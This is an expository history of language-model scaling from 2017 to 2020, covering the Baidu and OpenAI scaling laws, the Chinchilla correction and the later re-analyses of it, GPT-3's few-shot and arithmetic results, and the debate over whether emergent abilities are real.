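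LeCun did not believe in scaling language models either. Since 2016 he had compared intelligence to a cake, in which learning by prediction, without labels, is the bulk, learning from labelled examples is the icing, and reinforcement learning is the cherry. On this view GPT-2 was working on the largest part of intelligence, but scaling that part could not supply the others. OpenAI's work in 2019 was compatible with this, since Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 further with reinforcement learning from human preferences. Many people who believed in scaling could accept adding other kinds of learning in this way. They disagreed with LeCun more over whether text was rich enough to learn from by prediction.

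Researchers disagreed most deeply over whether predicting text amounts to understanding it. Ilya Sutskever told The New Yorker (2019) that if a machine like GPT-2 could predict the next word perfectly, "that would be the equivalent of understanding". Marcus called this fundamentally misguided and argued that people constantly understand sentences they didn't predict. Shakespeare's audience, for example, could follow his comparison of someone to a summer's day without predicting it.

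This shows that people can understand a sentence without having predicted it, but Sutskever had claimed only that perfect prediction would be enough for understanding. Marcus's trophy example supports that claim a little, because a system can't reliably predict the word "three" unless it somehow keeps count. But no real model predicts perfectly. Sutskever's claim, like Alexander's thought experiment, is about a limit, and the evidence from 2019 couldn't show how close larger models would get to it.

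### A forecast made in March 2019

Few people on either side made numerical predictions about what would come next. One exception was a LessWrong user who listed guesses about GPT-3 on 21 March 2019 and scored them after OpenAI published the model in 2020.

| Question | Guess in March 2019 | User's verdict in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| When will it appear? | 2020 | Right |
| Will OpenAI make it and publicise it? | Not publicly known until 2021, though others may build open versions | Wrong |
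| What data? | 400 GB of text, plus pictures | Right about text (570 GB after filtering), wrong about pictures |
| How many parameters? | 100 billion to a trillion | Right (175 billion) |
| How much compute? | No idea | Not scored |
| What will it do? | Translate, and turn text into pictures and pictures into text, at 70% of human performance | Wrong about pictures |

The user's guess about size was impressive. GPT-2 was a little over ten times as large as GPT-1, and another tenfold increase would have given about 15 billion parameters. The low end of the user's range was more than six times that.

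But a forecast of a model's size is mostly a forecast of what a company will do. OpenAI could choose how many parameters to give GPT-3, within the limits of its budget and the available hardware, but it had to test the model to find out how well it translated. Someone who expected GPT-3 to be a huge and expensive disappointment could have made the same guess about its size, so the fact that the guess was correct doesn't favour one view of scaling over another.

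The list did include one forecast of ability, the 70% of human performance, but without a named test, and the user didn't score that part for translation in 2020. Another LessWrong user suggested predicting outcomes instead, such as whether a model could write articles at a human level, without guessing how OpenAI would organise its projects. With a named test and a pass mark, such a prediction would have been closer to what a decisive test needs.

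### Money as a sign of conviction

Spending also shows what people believed at the time, and it is harder to fake than enthusiasm. In March 2019 OpenAI, until then a non-profit, set up a for-profit arm with a cap on investors' returns, and said it would need to invest billions of dollars in the coming years, partly in computing. Howard had guessed that renting the processors to train a model like GPT-2 would cost about $50,000, or perhaps $100,000 with trial and error. In July Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, about ten thousand times the higher figure.

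GPT-2 may have helped OpenAI secure Microsoft's investment. According to the notes for *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, a 2024 podcast interview with OpenAI's former vice-president of engineering David Luan, a GPT-2 demonstration with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, "resulted in Microsoft's initial $1b investment". This is the podcast hosts' summary, five years after the event, and Microsoft had other reasons to invest, such as gaining a large customer for its cloud computing business. The creation of OpenAI's for-profit arm is even weaker evidence of GPT-2's influence, because OpenAI announced it less than four weeks after the model and must have started planning it earlier.

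Investors can make large investments without being confident that they will succeed. If success would return 20 times the investment, for example, an investor would break even on average with only a 5% chance of success. Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI therefore shows that its executives took OpenAI's plans seriously, but not that they thought the scaling hypothesis was probably true.

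A report called *AI Generated Business*, quoted in the MetaFilter discussion *Moderate apocalypses*, found that OpenAI's marketing used the term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) most often at crucial points in its fundraising, so some of the company's public confidence may have been a way of attracting investment. The GPT-2 announcement doesn't fit this pattern well, since it came a few months before the Microsoft deal and made no AGI claim for the model.

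Researchers who believed in scaling also needed an organisation that could act on that belief. Luan recalled that Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, was already talking about trillion-parameter models at Google, which had far more compute than OpenAI. But Google researchers got their compute through a shared market of credits, and anyone who wanted to train a giant model had to persuade about 20 colleagues to give up their own work. While OpenAI was scaling up GPT-3, Luan worried every day that Google would train a giant model first.

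## Scaling laws and the forecasts they allowed, 2017 to 2020

GPT-2's four sizes suggested that larger models do better, but provided no formula for how much better. Researchers at Baidu had already fitted such formulas to other networks in 2017, and a team at OpenAI fitted a fuller set to transformers in January 2020. Believers in scale could now make numerical predictions that results from a larger model could disprove. But the formulas predicted only average loss, and the practical advice that came with them turned out to be wrong.

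### Learning curves at Baidu

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues measured how errors fall as training data grows in machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. In each field, they trained leading network designs of the time on samples of the training set, each about twice as large as the one before, and searched for the model size that did best on each sample. The work used about 50 years of processor time.

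In all four fields the errors followed a power law, as Deep Speech 2 had found for speech alone:

error = a × (training examples)^(−β)

| Task | Exponent β | Extra data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 0.309 | 9 times |
| Speech recognition | 0.299 | 10 times |
| Translation | 0.128 | 225 times |
| Predicting the next character | 0.094 | 1,600 times |
| Predicting the next word | 0.066 | 36,000 times |

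For the two language modelling tasks, "error" means the loss. The last column is calculated from the exponents, assuming that each curve continues that far.

Theory had mostly predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, but the measured exponents were much smaller, so real systems learned much more slowly than expected. The exponent depended far more on the task than on the network. Two quite different recurrent designs had almost the same exponent for predicting words, and better designs lowered the whole curve without making it steeper. This fits the scaling hypothesis because it suggests that a better design improves results once, while more data keeps improving them. But the language experiments included only recurrent networks, so they couldn't show whether a transformer would have a different exponent.

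On the largest samples, errors tended to drift above the power-law line. Hestness and colleagues attributed this to poor tuning, and closed much of the gap by adjusting the training settings. They were probably right, but if researchers respond to every departure from the line by tuning until it goes away, they may take a long time to recognise a real departure.

The paper drew less notice than OpenAI's 2020 work, though the reasons are uncertain. Hestness and colleagues presented their curves mainly as a tool to help engineers debug models, decide how much data to collect or plan new hardware, and they made no claim about general intelligence. Their results for language could also have looked discouraging because the exponents were so small.

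### OpenAI's three formulas

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, including Dario Amodei, Alec Radford and Tom Brown, varied model size, data and compute separately. They enlarged GPT-2's training set to about 23 billion tokens and trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, some on as few as 22 million tokens. They then measured the models' loss on pages not used in training.

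The loss L followed a separate power law for each of the three factors:

L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076, where N is the number of parameters

L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095, where D is the number of training tokens

L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050, where C is compute in petaflop/s-days

Each formula applies only when the other factors do not limit performance. The formula for parameters assumes plenty of data and long training, and the one for compute assumes the best split of compute between model size and data. The loss is measured in nats per token. A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the first formula gives a loss of about 2.3.

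| Factor | Range tested | Cut in loss from a tenfold increase | Cut from a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Six orders of magnitude | 16% | 41% |
| Data | About three | 20% | 48% |
| Compute | Eight | 11% | 29% |

The compute formula predicts that using a thousand times as much compute multiplies a model's loss by 1000^(−0.050), or about 0.71. A loss of 3 nats per token would fall to 2.1, and perplexity would fall from about 20 to about 8. The forecast isn't very sensitive to small errors in the exponent, since an exponent of 0.048 would cut the loss by 28% instead of 29%. But returns diminish steeply, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute.

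With the number of parameters fixed, the ratio of a network's width to its depth could vary by a factor of 40 with only a slight effect on the loss. A network with 6 very wide layers reached a loss within 3% of that of GPT-2's 48-layer design. The type of network mattered more than its shape. LSTMs matched transformers on tokens near the start of a text but fell behind on later ones, where the model has more context to use.

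Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide additional compute between model size and data, and wrote that "big models may be more important than big data". They found that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the amount of data only as C^0.27, where C is compute. With a thousand times more compute, a developer should make the model about 155 times larger and train it on only 6.5 times as much text. Large models learn more from each token, so it is more efficient to train a very large model and stop well before it has finished improving.

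### What a loss forecast leaves out

These formulas forecast the average loss on text similar to the training text. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss on other kinds of text, such as books and Wikipedia, fell in parallel. The formulas do not forecast which abilities a model will have at a given loss, or when a particular ability will appear. The team said that researchers still had to investigate whether lower loss would improve performance on useful tasks. They compared loss to economic growth, where a smooth overall trend does not show which inventions contributed to it.

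There was no accepted theory of why the power laws held. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" compared them to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without describing its molecules. The motion of molecules explains the gas law, but the scaling laws had no equivalent explanation, so it was hard to know how far to trust them outside the range tested.

A power law makes a straight line on logarithmic axes, so a bend in that line would have been the clearest evidence against the forecast. If models trained with ten or a hundred times more compute had a loss well above the line, anyone could have measured the failure. This made the 2020 formulas much easier to test than OpenAI's 2019 prediction that more compute and data would help by an unspecified amount. GPT-3, released four months after the formulas, stayed close to the line.

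Kaplan and colleagues saw no flattening of the trend in their own data, but they expected it eventually, because nobody can predict text perfectly and the loss can't reach zero. They estimated where it would come by comparing two of their formulas. If training data grew as slowly with compute (C) as they recommended, the data formula would allow loss to fall only as about C^(−0.03), while the compute formula predicted that it would fall as C^(−0.050). The two curves cross at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, beyond which the formulas can't both hold. The team thought each figure could be off by a factor of ten in either direction.

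A bend at that point might have meant either that transformers had reached their limit or, as the team conjectured, that they had extracted all the reliable information in the text. A much earlier bend would have been harder to attribute to the text running out of information.

### Larger models and a suspected bend

Before GPT-3 appeared, several companies trained models larger than GPT-2, including Nvidia's Megatron-LM and Google's T5 in 2019, and Google's Meena and Microsoft's Turing-NLG in early 2020. The performance of these and a few other models gave Gwern Branwen, who was sympathetic to scaling, the impression that the curves had started to bend, despite the published scaling laws. Branwen described this impression in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, after GPT-3 had changed it, and didn't specify which scores it was based on.

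Under a power law, each tenfold increase in parameters lowers the loss by less than the one before. By the 2020 formula relating loss to parameter count, going from 1.5 to 15 billion parameters lowers the loss by 0.37 nats, and going from 15 to 150 billion lowers it by 0.31. On linear axes, the curve appears to level off even when results match the forecast.

The new models also differed in their training text, design and purpose; Meena, for example, was a chatbot. Comparing such models can't show how a single curve will continue, which is why Kaplan and colleagues had trained a family of models in the same way. Branwen also pointed to Meena as a hint that lower loss matters, because a chart related its perplexity to how human its conversation seemed.

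### Chinchilla and the balance of size and data

Developers largely followed the advice to favour model size over data. In March 2022, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind found in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that this had been a mistake. They trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and concluded that model size and data should grow at the same rate.

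"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (2022) used three methods to estimate how model size and training data should grow with compute, C. One method fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes at each, with smaller models getting more tokens so that every model in the group used the same compute. At each budget, loss was lowest at an intermediate size, since models below it were too small and models above it were trained on too little text. From these nine low points, the paper estimated that the best size grows as C^0.49 and the best amount of data as C^0.51. The other two methods gave exponents for size of 0.50 and 0.46, also well below the 0.73 estimated in 2020.

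DeepMind then tested the result at full scale by training a new model, Chinchilla. It had a quarter as many parameters as DeepMind's Gopher but was trained on more than four times as much text, using about the same compute.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
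| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, the multiple-choice test on which Gopher had scored 60%. Professional-level forecasters had expected the best score to reach only 63.4% by June 2023. Chinchilla also did worse than Gopher on only four of 62 tasks from BIG-bench, another collection of tests. The comparison wasn't perfectly controlled, because Hoffmann and colleagues also changed the optimiser and made small changes to the vocabulary. They could afford only this one comparison at large scale.

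Their third method fitted a formula with three parts:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, because text is partly unpredictable. The second part is the penalty for a limited number of parameters, and the third is the penalty for limited data. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, later corrected the constants, and with their values the formula shows what was wrong with Gopher:

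| Model | Unavoidable loss | Penalty for limited size | Penalty for limited data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 1.817 | 0.050 | 0.132 | 1.999 |
| Chinchilla | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |

By this calculation, Gopher's shortage of data added more than twice as much to its predicted loss as its limited size did. Chinchilla's total predicted loss is only about 1.3% lower than Gopher's, yet Chinchilla did far better on MMLU and BIG-bench.

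The correction left the general case for scaling intact. It meant that the giant models of 2020 and 2021 had used their compute inefficiently, so their results understated what that compute could achieve. But it weakened the belief that adding parameters was enough, and it made the supply of good text a more urgent problem. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with a trillion parameters would need about 21 trillion tokens.

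### Why the 2020 advice was wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually during training. Kaplan and colleagues had lowered it on the same schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for all their models, and Hoffmann and colleagues argued that this made short training runs perform worse than they could have.

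Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation with more than 900 training runs. They reproduced the original OpenAI result, then changed one part of the method at a time. Their starting exponent is higher than 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues had reached that figure only after an adjustment for batch size, the amount of text processed in each step. The results on one of their two datasets were:

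| Method | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 2020 method | 0.84 |
| Count the compute used by the last layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up at the start of training | 0.60 |
| Match the learning rate schedule to each run | 0.57 |
| Tune the settings for each model size, with a constant learning rate after warm-up | 0.50 |

Matching the schedule made little difference, and the final version reached Chinchilla's exponent without lowering the learning rate. The original explanation for the correction was therefore mostly wrong, although the correction itself was right.

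Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced most of the discrepancy to how the OpenAI team counted parameters. Kaplan and colleagues had left out the embedding parameters, which represent the vocabulary, because the trends looked cleaner without them. These are a negligible share of a large model's parameters, but in a model with 10 million other parameters they can make up about half the total. Pearce and Song started from Chinchilla's formula, removed the embedding parameters and restricted the sizes to those tested in 2020. They got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78, close to Kaplan and colleagues' 0.73, which was misleading for larger models.

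### Checks on Chinchilla

Chinchilla's analysis also had errors. Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed its data from the published plots and found that the fitting procedure for its third method, a three-part formula, had stopped too early. The reported margins of error were so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 experiments, when the team had probably run fewer than 500. After correction, the third method agreed with the other two.

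Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that Chinchilla's published parameter counts differed by up to 15.2% from those given by a standard formula. Both sets of counts still gave a best ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reported that the three-part formula fits Chinchilla's data less well than more flexible methods do, but the paper's own exponents were 0.48 for model size and 0.50 for data.

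Other recent work raises doubts about the details. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) identified systematic biases in the valley method, the most widely used of the three. *Skaling* (2026) combined features of the 2020 and 2022 formulas and got lower errors than Chinchilla's formula in most of its tests. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, reported that choices about training and curve fitting can significantly change a study's conclusions. The rough balance between model size and data seems well supported, but long extrapolations should have wide margins of error.

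Developers now often depart from the 20-to-1 rule on purpose. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the rule minimises loss for a given training budget but leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. A company with many users can save money by training a smaller model on far more than 20 tokens per parameter.

### What survived of the 2020 claim

The claim that loss falls predictably with scale held up, but the advice to put most new compute into model size did not. The straight line also needed a correction, because the 2020 compute formula has no minimum loss. In the revised formula, only the loss above that minimum follows a power law, and Pearce and Song give its compute exponent as 0.178 with the corrected constants.

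The difference is small at first. For the imaginary model with a loss of 3 nats, a thousandfold increase in compute lowers the loss to 2.12 nats under the 2020 formula and 2.16 under the revised one. A second thousandfold increase lowers it to 1.50 and 1.92, respectively. The comparison is only illustrative because the formulas were fitted to different texts and vocabularies, but it shows how a straight-line forecast can work well over the range tested and become far too optimistic beyond it.

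OpenAI later used a formula with a floor to predict GPT-4's final loss with high accuracy. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company made the prediction shortly after training began, using much smaller models trained with up to 10,000 times less compute.

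## GPT-3 and learning from examples in the prompt, May 2020

The scaling laws of January 2020 predicted how far a larger model's loss would fall, but not which tasks the model could do. On 28 May 2020, Brown and colleagues at OpenAI published results from GPT-3, a model large enough to test the loss prediction and show what tasks a larger model could do. Its loss was close to the prediction, and it did many tasks well after seeing a few solved examples in its prompt, including three-digit sums that a model a thirteenth of its size nearly always got wrong. Researchers still argue about whether such gains were as sudden as they looked, and whether the model learned anything from the examples.

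### What OpenAI changed

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, about 117 times as many as GPT-2. The largest earlier language model that used all its parameters on every token had 17 billion. Brown and colleagues kept GPT-2's architecture, except that some layers now drew mainly on nearby tokens, which saves computation. They doubled both the number of layers, to 96, and the length of the context window.

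About 60% of GPT-3's training text came from Common Crawl, the web archive that GPT-2's developers had avoided. OpenAI filtered the archive with a classifier that favoured pages resembling WebText and other high-quality collections, and added a larger version of WebText, two collections of books and the English Wikipedia. About 7% of the words were in languages other than English. Training took several thousand petaflop/s-days, compared with tens for GPT-2.

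GPT-3 differed from GPT-2 in size, training text and compute, so comparing the two doesn't separate the effects of each. The eight versions of GPT-3 give cleaner evidence about size, because OpenAI trained each of them on 300 billion tokens from the same mixture of text.

### The hypothesis and an invented word

GPT-2 had shown that a prompt could set a task, but it did most tasks badly. Brown and colleagues noted that GPT-2 was more than 35 points behind the best system on CoQA, a test of conversational question answering. They called a model's picking up a task from its prompt "in-context learning". Because this relies on the many skills stored in the model's parameters, and loss was known to fall smoothly with size, they thought it plausible that "in-context learning abilities might show similarly strong gains with scale".

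The hypothesis predicted that larger models would perform better but didn't specify by how much. The paper's list of contributions credits Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish with first predicting that a giant language model would show continued gains, and calls Ilya Sutskever an early advocate of scaling such models. OpenAI published the list with the results, so it isn't evidence of how specific the prediction was beforehand.

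One of the paper's few-shot prompts began with a solved example, which defined a "whatpu" as a small, furry animal native to Tanzania and used the word in a sentence. The prompt then defined doing a "farduddle" as jumping up and down really fast, and ended with a request for a sentence using that word. GPT-3 wrote about a game of tag in which an excited little sister "started doing these crazy farduddles".

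The researchers tried five invented words in one sitting, without repeating any prompt, and GPT-3 wrote an at least plausible sentence for each. The oddest was "We screeghed at each other for several minutes", for "screeg", which meant to swing a sword at something.

### The loss curve held

To check the scaling law, Brown and colleagues plotted loss against compute for the eight models and six much smaller ones. The results extended the earlier trend by two orders of magnitude, with "only a slight (if any) departure" from the power law. Elsewhere in the paper, they wrote that a reader could perhaps detect a slight bend. If loss has a floor, as the revised formula of 2022 assumes, the curve would be expected to bend slightly upward, but the departure was too small to show whether a floor exists.

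GPT-3 also set a record on Penn Treebank, an old collection of newspaper text, lowering perplexity from GPT-2's 35.8 to 20.5, an improvement of about 0.8 bits per word. The researchers had to drop most of the other datasets on which GPT-2 had set records because GPT-3's training text contained much of them.

### Whether larger models gained more from examples

Across 42 benchmarks, average accuracy rose with size both with and without examples in the prompt, and it rose faster with them. This supports the hypothesis, although Brown and colleagues warned against treating the average as a rigorous measure. Individual tasks varied a great deal:

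| Test | Smallest model, no examples | Smallest model, few-shot | GPT-3, no examples | GPT-3, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 42.7% | 22.0% | 76.2% | 86.4% |
| WebQuestions (facts) | 1.8% | 5.5% | 14.4% | 41.5% |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 4.2% | 7.0% | 64.3% | 71.2% |
| SAT analogies | 35.6% | 30.5% | 53.7% | 65.2% |
| HellaSwag (endings of stories and instructions) | 33.7% | 33.5% | 78.9% | 79.3% |
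| ARC Challenge (school science) | 26.6% | 25.5% | 51.4% | 51.5% |

On WebQuestions, examples in the prompt added 27 points to the largest model's score and less than 4 to the smallest's. On HellaSwag and ARC, examples made almost no difference at either size, so the largest model's much higher scores there came from something other than better use of examples.

On LAMBADA, GPT-2 had often continued the sentence instead of ending it. To prevent this, GPT-3's few-shot prompt presented each passage as a fill-in-the-blank exercise. The largest model apparently recognised the format, while the smallest did much worse with it than without it.

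One of the few sceptical claims to include a number also concerned LAMBADA. A month before GPT-3, Bisk and colleagues had pointed out that doubling the size of the best model had improved its accuracy on the test by only 1.5%, and had argued that much more hardware and data were "not the path forward". GPT-3 raised the record from 68.0% to 76.2% without examples in the prompt and 86.4% with them. This was good evidence against the claim that gains from scaling had nearly run out on this test, but it didn't address their main argument, that text alone can't provide understanding.

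The researchers tried to remove test questions from GPT-3's training text, but a bug left some in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. Instead, they rescored it on only the questions that shared no 13-word sequence with the training text. Most scores barely changed. LAMBADA overlapped substantially with the training text, but accuracy on its passages without overlap was within 0.5% of accuracy on the full set.

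### Arithmetic and analogies

The researchers wrote ten arithmetic tests of 2,000 random problems each, phrased as questions such as "What is 48 plus 76?" The models had to produce the exact answer. The table gives Brown and colleagues' results for addition:

| Parameters | Two digits, no examples | Two digits, one example | Two digits, 50 examples | Three digits, 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
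| 125 million | 0.70% | 2.00% | 2.00% | 0.15% |
| 350 million | 0.65% | 0.55% | 4.10% | 0.45% |
| 760 million | 0.70% | 3.15% | 3.50% | 0.30% |
| 1.3 billion | 0.85% | 4.00% | 4.50% | 0.55% |
| 2.7 billion | 1.10% | 12.1% | 8.90% | 0.75% |
| 6.7 billion | 2.54% | 19.6% | 11.9% | 0.90% |
| 13 billion | 15.4% | 73.0% | 55.5% | 8.40% |
| 175 billion | 76.9% | 99.6% | 100% | 80.4% |

Every model up to 6.7 billion parameters scored under 20% on two-digit addition, however many examples the prompt contained. Doubling the size to 13 billion raised the few-shot score from 11.9% to 55.5%. The next model, thirteen times larger, scored 100%. There was no model in between, so the improvement may have been gradual over that range.

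GPT-3 also got 98.9% of two-digit subtractions right and 94.2% of three-digit ones. It scored only 29.2% on two-digit multiplication, 25.5% on four-digit addition and 9.3% on five-digit addition.

GPT-3 may have memorised the answers to two-digit sums, since there are only 10,000 of them, but there are a million three-digit sums. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for their 2,000 three-digit additions, written with either a plus sign or the word "plus", and found 17. For subtraction they found 2. The search would have missed sums in tables or in sentences such as "200 calories from the cereal and 150 from the milk make 350", but such cases are unlikely to have covered 80% of the problems.

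GPT-3 often failed to carry a 1, which the researchers took as a sign that it was attempting the calculation. But a model that had memorised single-digit sums and applied them column by column would make the same mistake. GPT-3 also had not learned a method that worked equally well on numbers of any length. It scored 80.4% on three-digit sums but only 9.3% on five-digit sums. If it had been equally reliable in every column, its five-digit score would have been about 70%. The way the model splits long numbers into tokens may explain some of the shortfall.

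The SAT, an American college entrance exam, included analogy questions until 2005. A typical one gives "audacious is to boldness" and asks which of five other word pairs has the same relationship. GPT-3 answered 65.2% of 374 such questions correctly after seeing 20 examples, while college applicants had averaged 57% and guessing would give 20%. Without examples, it scored 53.7%. The 13-billion-parameter model gained less than a point from the same examples.

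Larger models also wrote more convincing news articles. About 80 people per model tried to distinguish real articles from generated ones, each about 200 words long. They were right 76% of the time for the smallest model and 52% for GPT-3, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

### Where GPT-3 trailed, and what OpenAI thought was missing

GPT-3 had no fine-tuning, and on most tests it did worse than the best fine-tuned systems:

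| Test | GPT-3, few-shot | Best fine-tuned system |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| CoQA | 85.0 | 90.7 |
| SuperGLUE (eight language tasks) | 71.8 | 89.0 |
| Natural Questions | 29.9 | 44.5 |
| RACE, high-school exams | 46.8 | 90.0 |
| DROP (reading with numbers) | 36.5 | 89.1 |
| WiC (whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences) | 49.4 | 76.1 |

GPT-3 was generally weak at comparing two pieces of text. On WiC, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it scored 49.4, no better than chance, and Brown and colleagues could not find a prompt wording that helped. On ANLI, a set of deliberately difficult questions about whether one sentence follows from another, all the smaller models performed at chance, and GPT-3 was only a little better. The team suspected that reading strictly from left to right was part of the problem. No version of GPT-3 could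 spell words backwards, even with 100 examples in the prompt.

GPT-3 was much better at translation than GPT-2. It scored 21.2 BLEU from French into English with only an instruction and 39.2 with 64 examples, compared with 11.5 for GPT-2. The gain can't be credited to size alone, because OpenAI had stopped removing non-English text from the training data.

The paper's section on limitations is surprisingly cautious for a document that people often cite as proof of the scaling hypothesis. Its central sentence reads, in part, "scaling pure self-supervised prediction is likely to hit limits". Self-supervised prediction means learning from text without labels, as GPT-3 did. Brown and colleagues gave several reasons:

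- The training objective counts every token equally, whether or not it matters.
- A useful assistant may need to take actions towards a goal, and GPT-3 learned only to predict.
- GPT-3 had no experience of video or the physical world. It had trouble with questions such as whether cheese would melt in the fridge.
- It needed far more text than a person sees in a lifetime.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" said that "augmentation with a different approach" would probably be necessary, and suggested learning from human preferences, reinforcement learning and adding images. It concluded that very large language models "may be an important ingredient" in general language systems. This claim is weaker than the strong scaling hypothesis, although a supporter could reply that images and rewards can be scaled too.

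### Code, an ability the paper did not test

None of the paper's tests involved programming. In June 2020 OpenAI began letting outsiders send prompts to GPT-3, and users soon found that it could write short pieces of code. In July the developer Sharif Shameem showed it turning plain descriptions of a web page's layout into code for the page.

GPT-3's ability to write code was persuasive because, like the sentiment neuron of 2017, it appeared without anyone aiming for it. But users choose which results to post. When OpenAI measured the skill a year later, in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), GPT-3 solved none of 164 short Python problems. Further training on public code, rather than a larger network, enabled Codex, another GPT model, to solve 28.8% at the first attempt.

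In the discussion under *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), the blogger nostalgebraist found that even Codex was unreliable. Much like GPT-3 with ordinary text, it often did the right thing, but not predictably.

### Were the jumps real?

GPT-3's arithmetic later became a standard example in a dispute over "emergent" abilities. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On this definition, nobody can predict the ability by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. Wei, Tay and colleagues listed 137 such abilities and found few compelling explanations for them, according to *Emergence* (2025), a review of the concept across the sciences.

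A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) asked in a paper title, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* In a passage that *Emergence* reproduces, they argued that the jumps appear "due to the researcher's choice of metric". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a simple version of how this can happen. Suppose a hidden score improves steadily with size, and a test reports only whether it has passed a threshold:

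hidden score = a × log(size) + b

reported result = 1 if the hidden score is above the threshold, and 0 otherwise

The reported result jumps from 0 to 1 although nothing abrupt happened to the model.

Tasks with many steps have a similar effect. In a comment on nostalgebraist's essay in 2021, a user called janus considered a task of 100 tokens that fails if any one of them is wrong:

chance of success = (accuracy per token)^100

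A model that is right on 90% of tokens almost never succeeds at a task that requires 100 correct tokens in a row. At 99% it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% about 90% of the time.

Exact-match arithmetic has this form, since one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong. A rough correction for GPT-3's three-digit sums assumes that every answer has four digits and that mistakes in them are independent. The few-shot scores then imply that the smallest model got 20% of digits right, the 6.7-billion-parameter model 31%, the 13-billion one 54% and the largest 95%. From the 6.7-billion model to the largest, correct answers rose from 0.9% to 80.4%, while correct digits rose from 31% to 95%. Some of the jump remains even in digits, because the doubling from 6.7 to 13 billion parameters adds 23 points, about twice as much as the fiftyfold increase from the smallest model to the 6.7-billion one.

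This calculation is crude. Some digits are harder to get right than others, a missed carry can make more than one digit wrong, and the smallest model's score rests on three correct answers out of 2,000. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo did a more careful analysis by retesting models from the GPT-3 family and counting how many tokens of each answer would need correcting. On this measure, the improvement with size looked gradual.

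nostalgebraist had raised a difficulty with explanations based on many steps. Ordinary writing also takes many steps, yet its quality improves smoothly. One reason may be that a slightly odd word rarely ruins a text. Compounding produces a jump only on tasks where small mistakes are fatal, and only while accuracy per step is passing through a certain range. nostalgebraist also suggested that a sum might need several steps inside the network, one after another in successive layers. In that case, the sudden improvement could come partly from the model and not just from the scoring.

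Other researchers have found jumps that remain after a change of metric. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, followed models through training on two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and its Chinese counterpart C-Eval. Besides accuracy, they recorded the probability given to the right answer and the Brier score, which averages the squared error of the predicted probabilities:

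Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (correct value − predicted probability)²

The sum covers all the options of all N questions, and the correct value is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. All three measures began to improve only after the model's loss fell below a certain threshold. If this holds widely, loss predicts when an ability will appear better than size does, but researchers still have to find the threshold for each task.

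*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed suddenly and at the same time while a small model was training. This shows that abrupt change can happen, but not that it happened in GPT-3's arithmetic. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. It is still unknown which of the remaining jumps reflect a real change inside the model.

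Both sides seem partly right about GPT-3. Exact-match scoring exaggerated how suddenly it learned to add, but a model that gets half the digits right is of little use to someone who needs correct sums. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that the dispute is about how a metric relates to real mastery of the task as well as about its mathematical form. Counting correct digits is more useful for forecasting. A researcher who had done this with the smaller models might have predicted the improvement, but nobody is known to have published such a forecast.

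### Did the examples teach the task or identify it?

Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from its prompts or recognised tasks it had learned in training. They thought the answer varied by task. Translation had to be learned in training, as it had been with GPT-2, but they considered unscrambling words and using invented ones more likely to be learned from the prompt.

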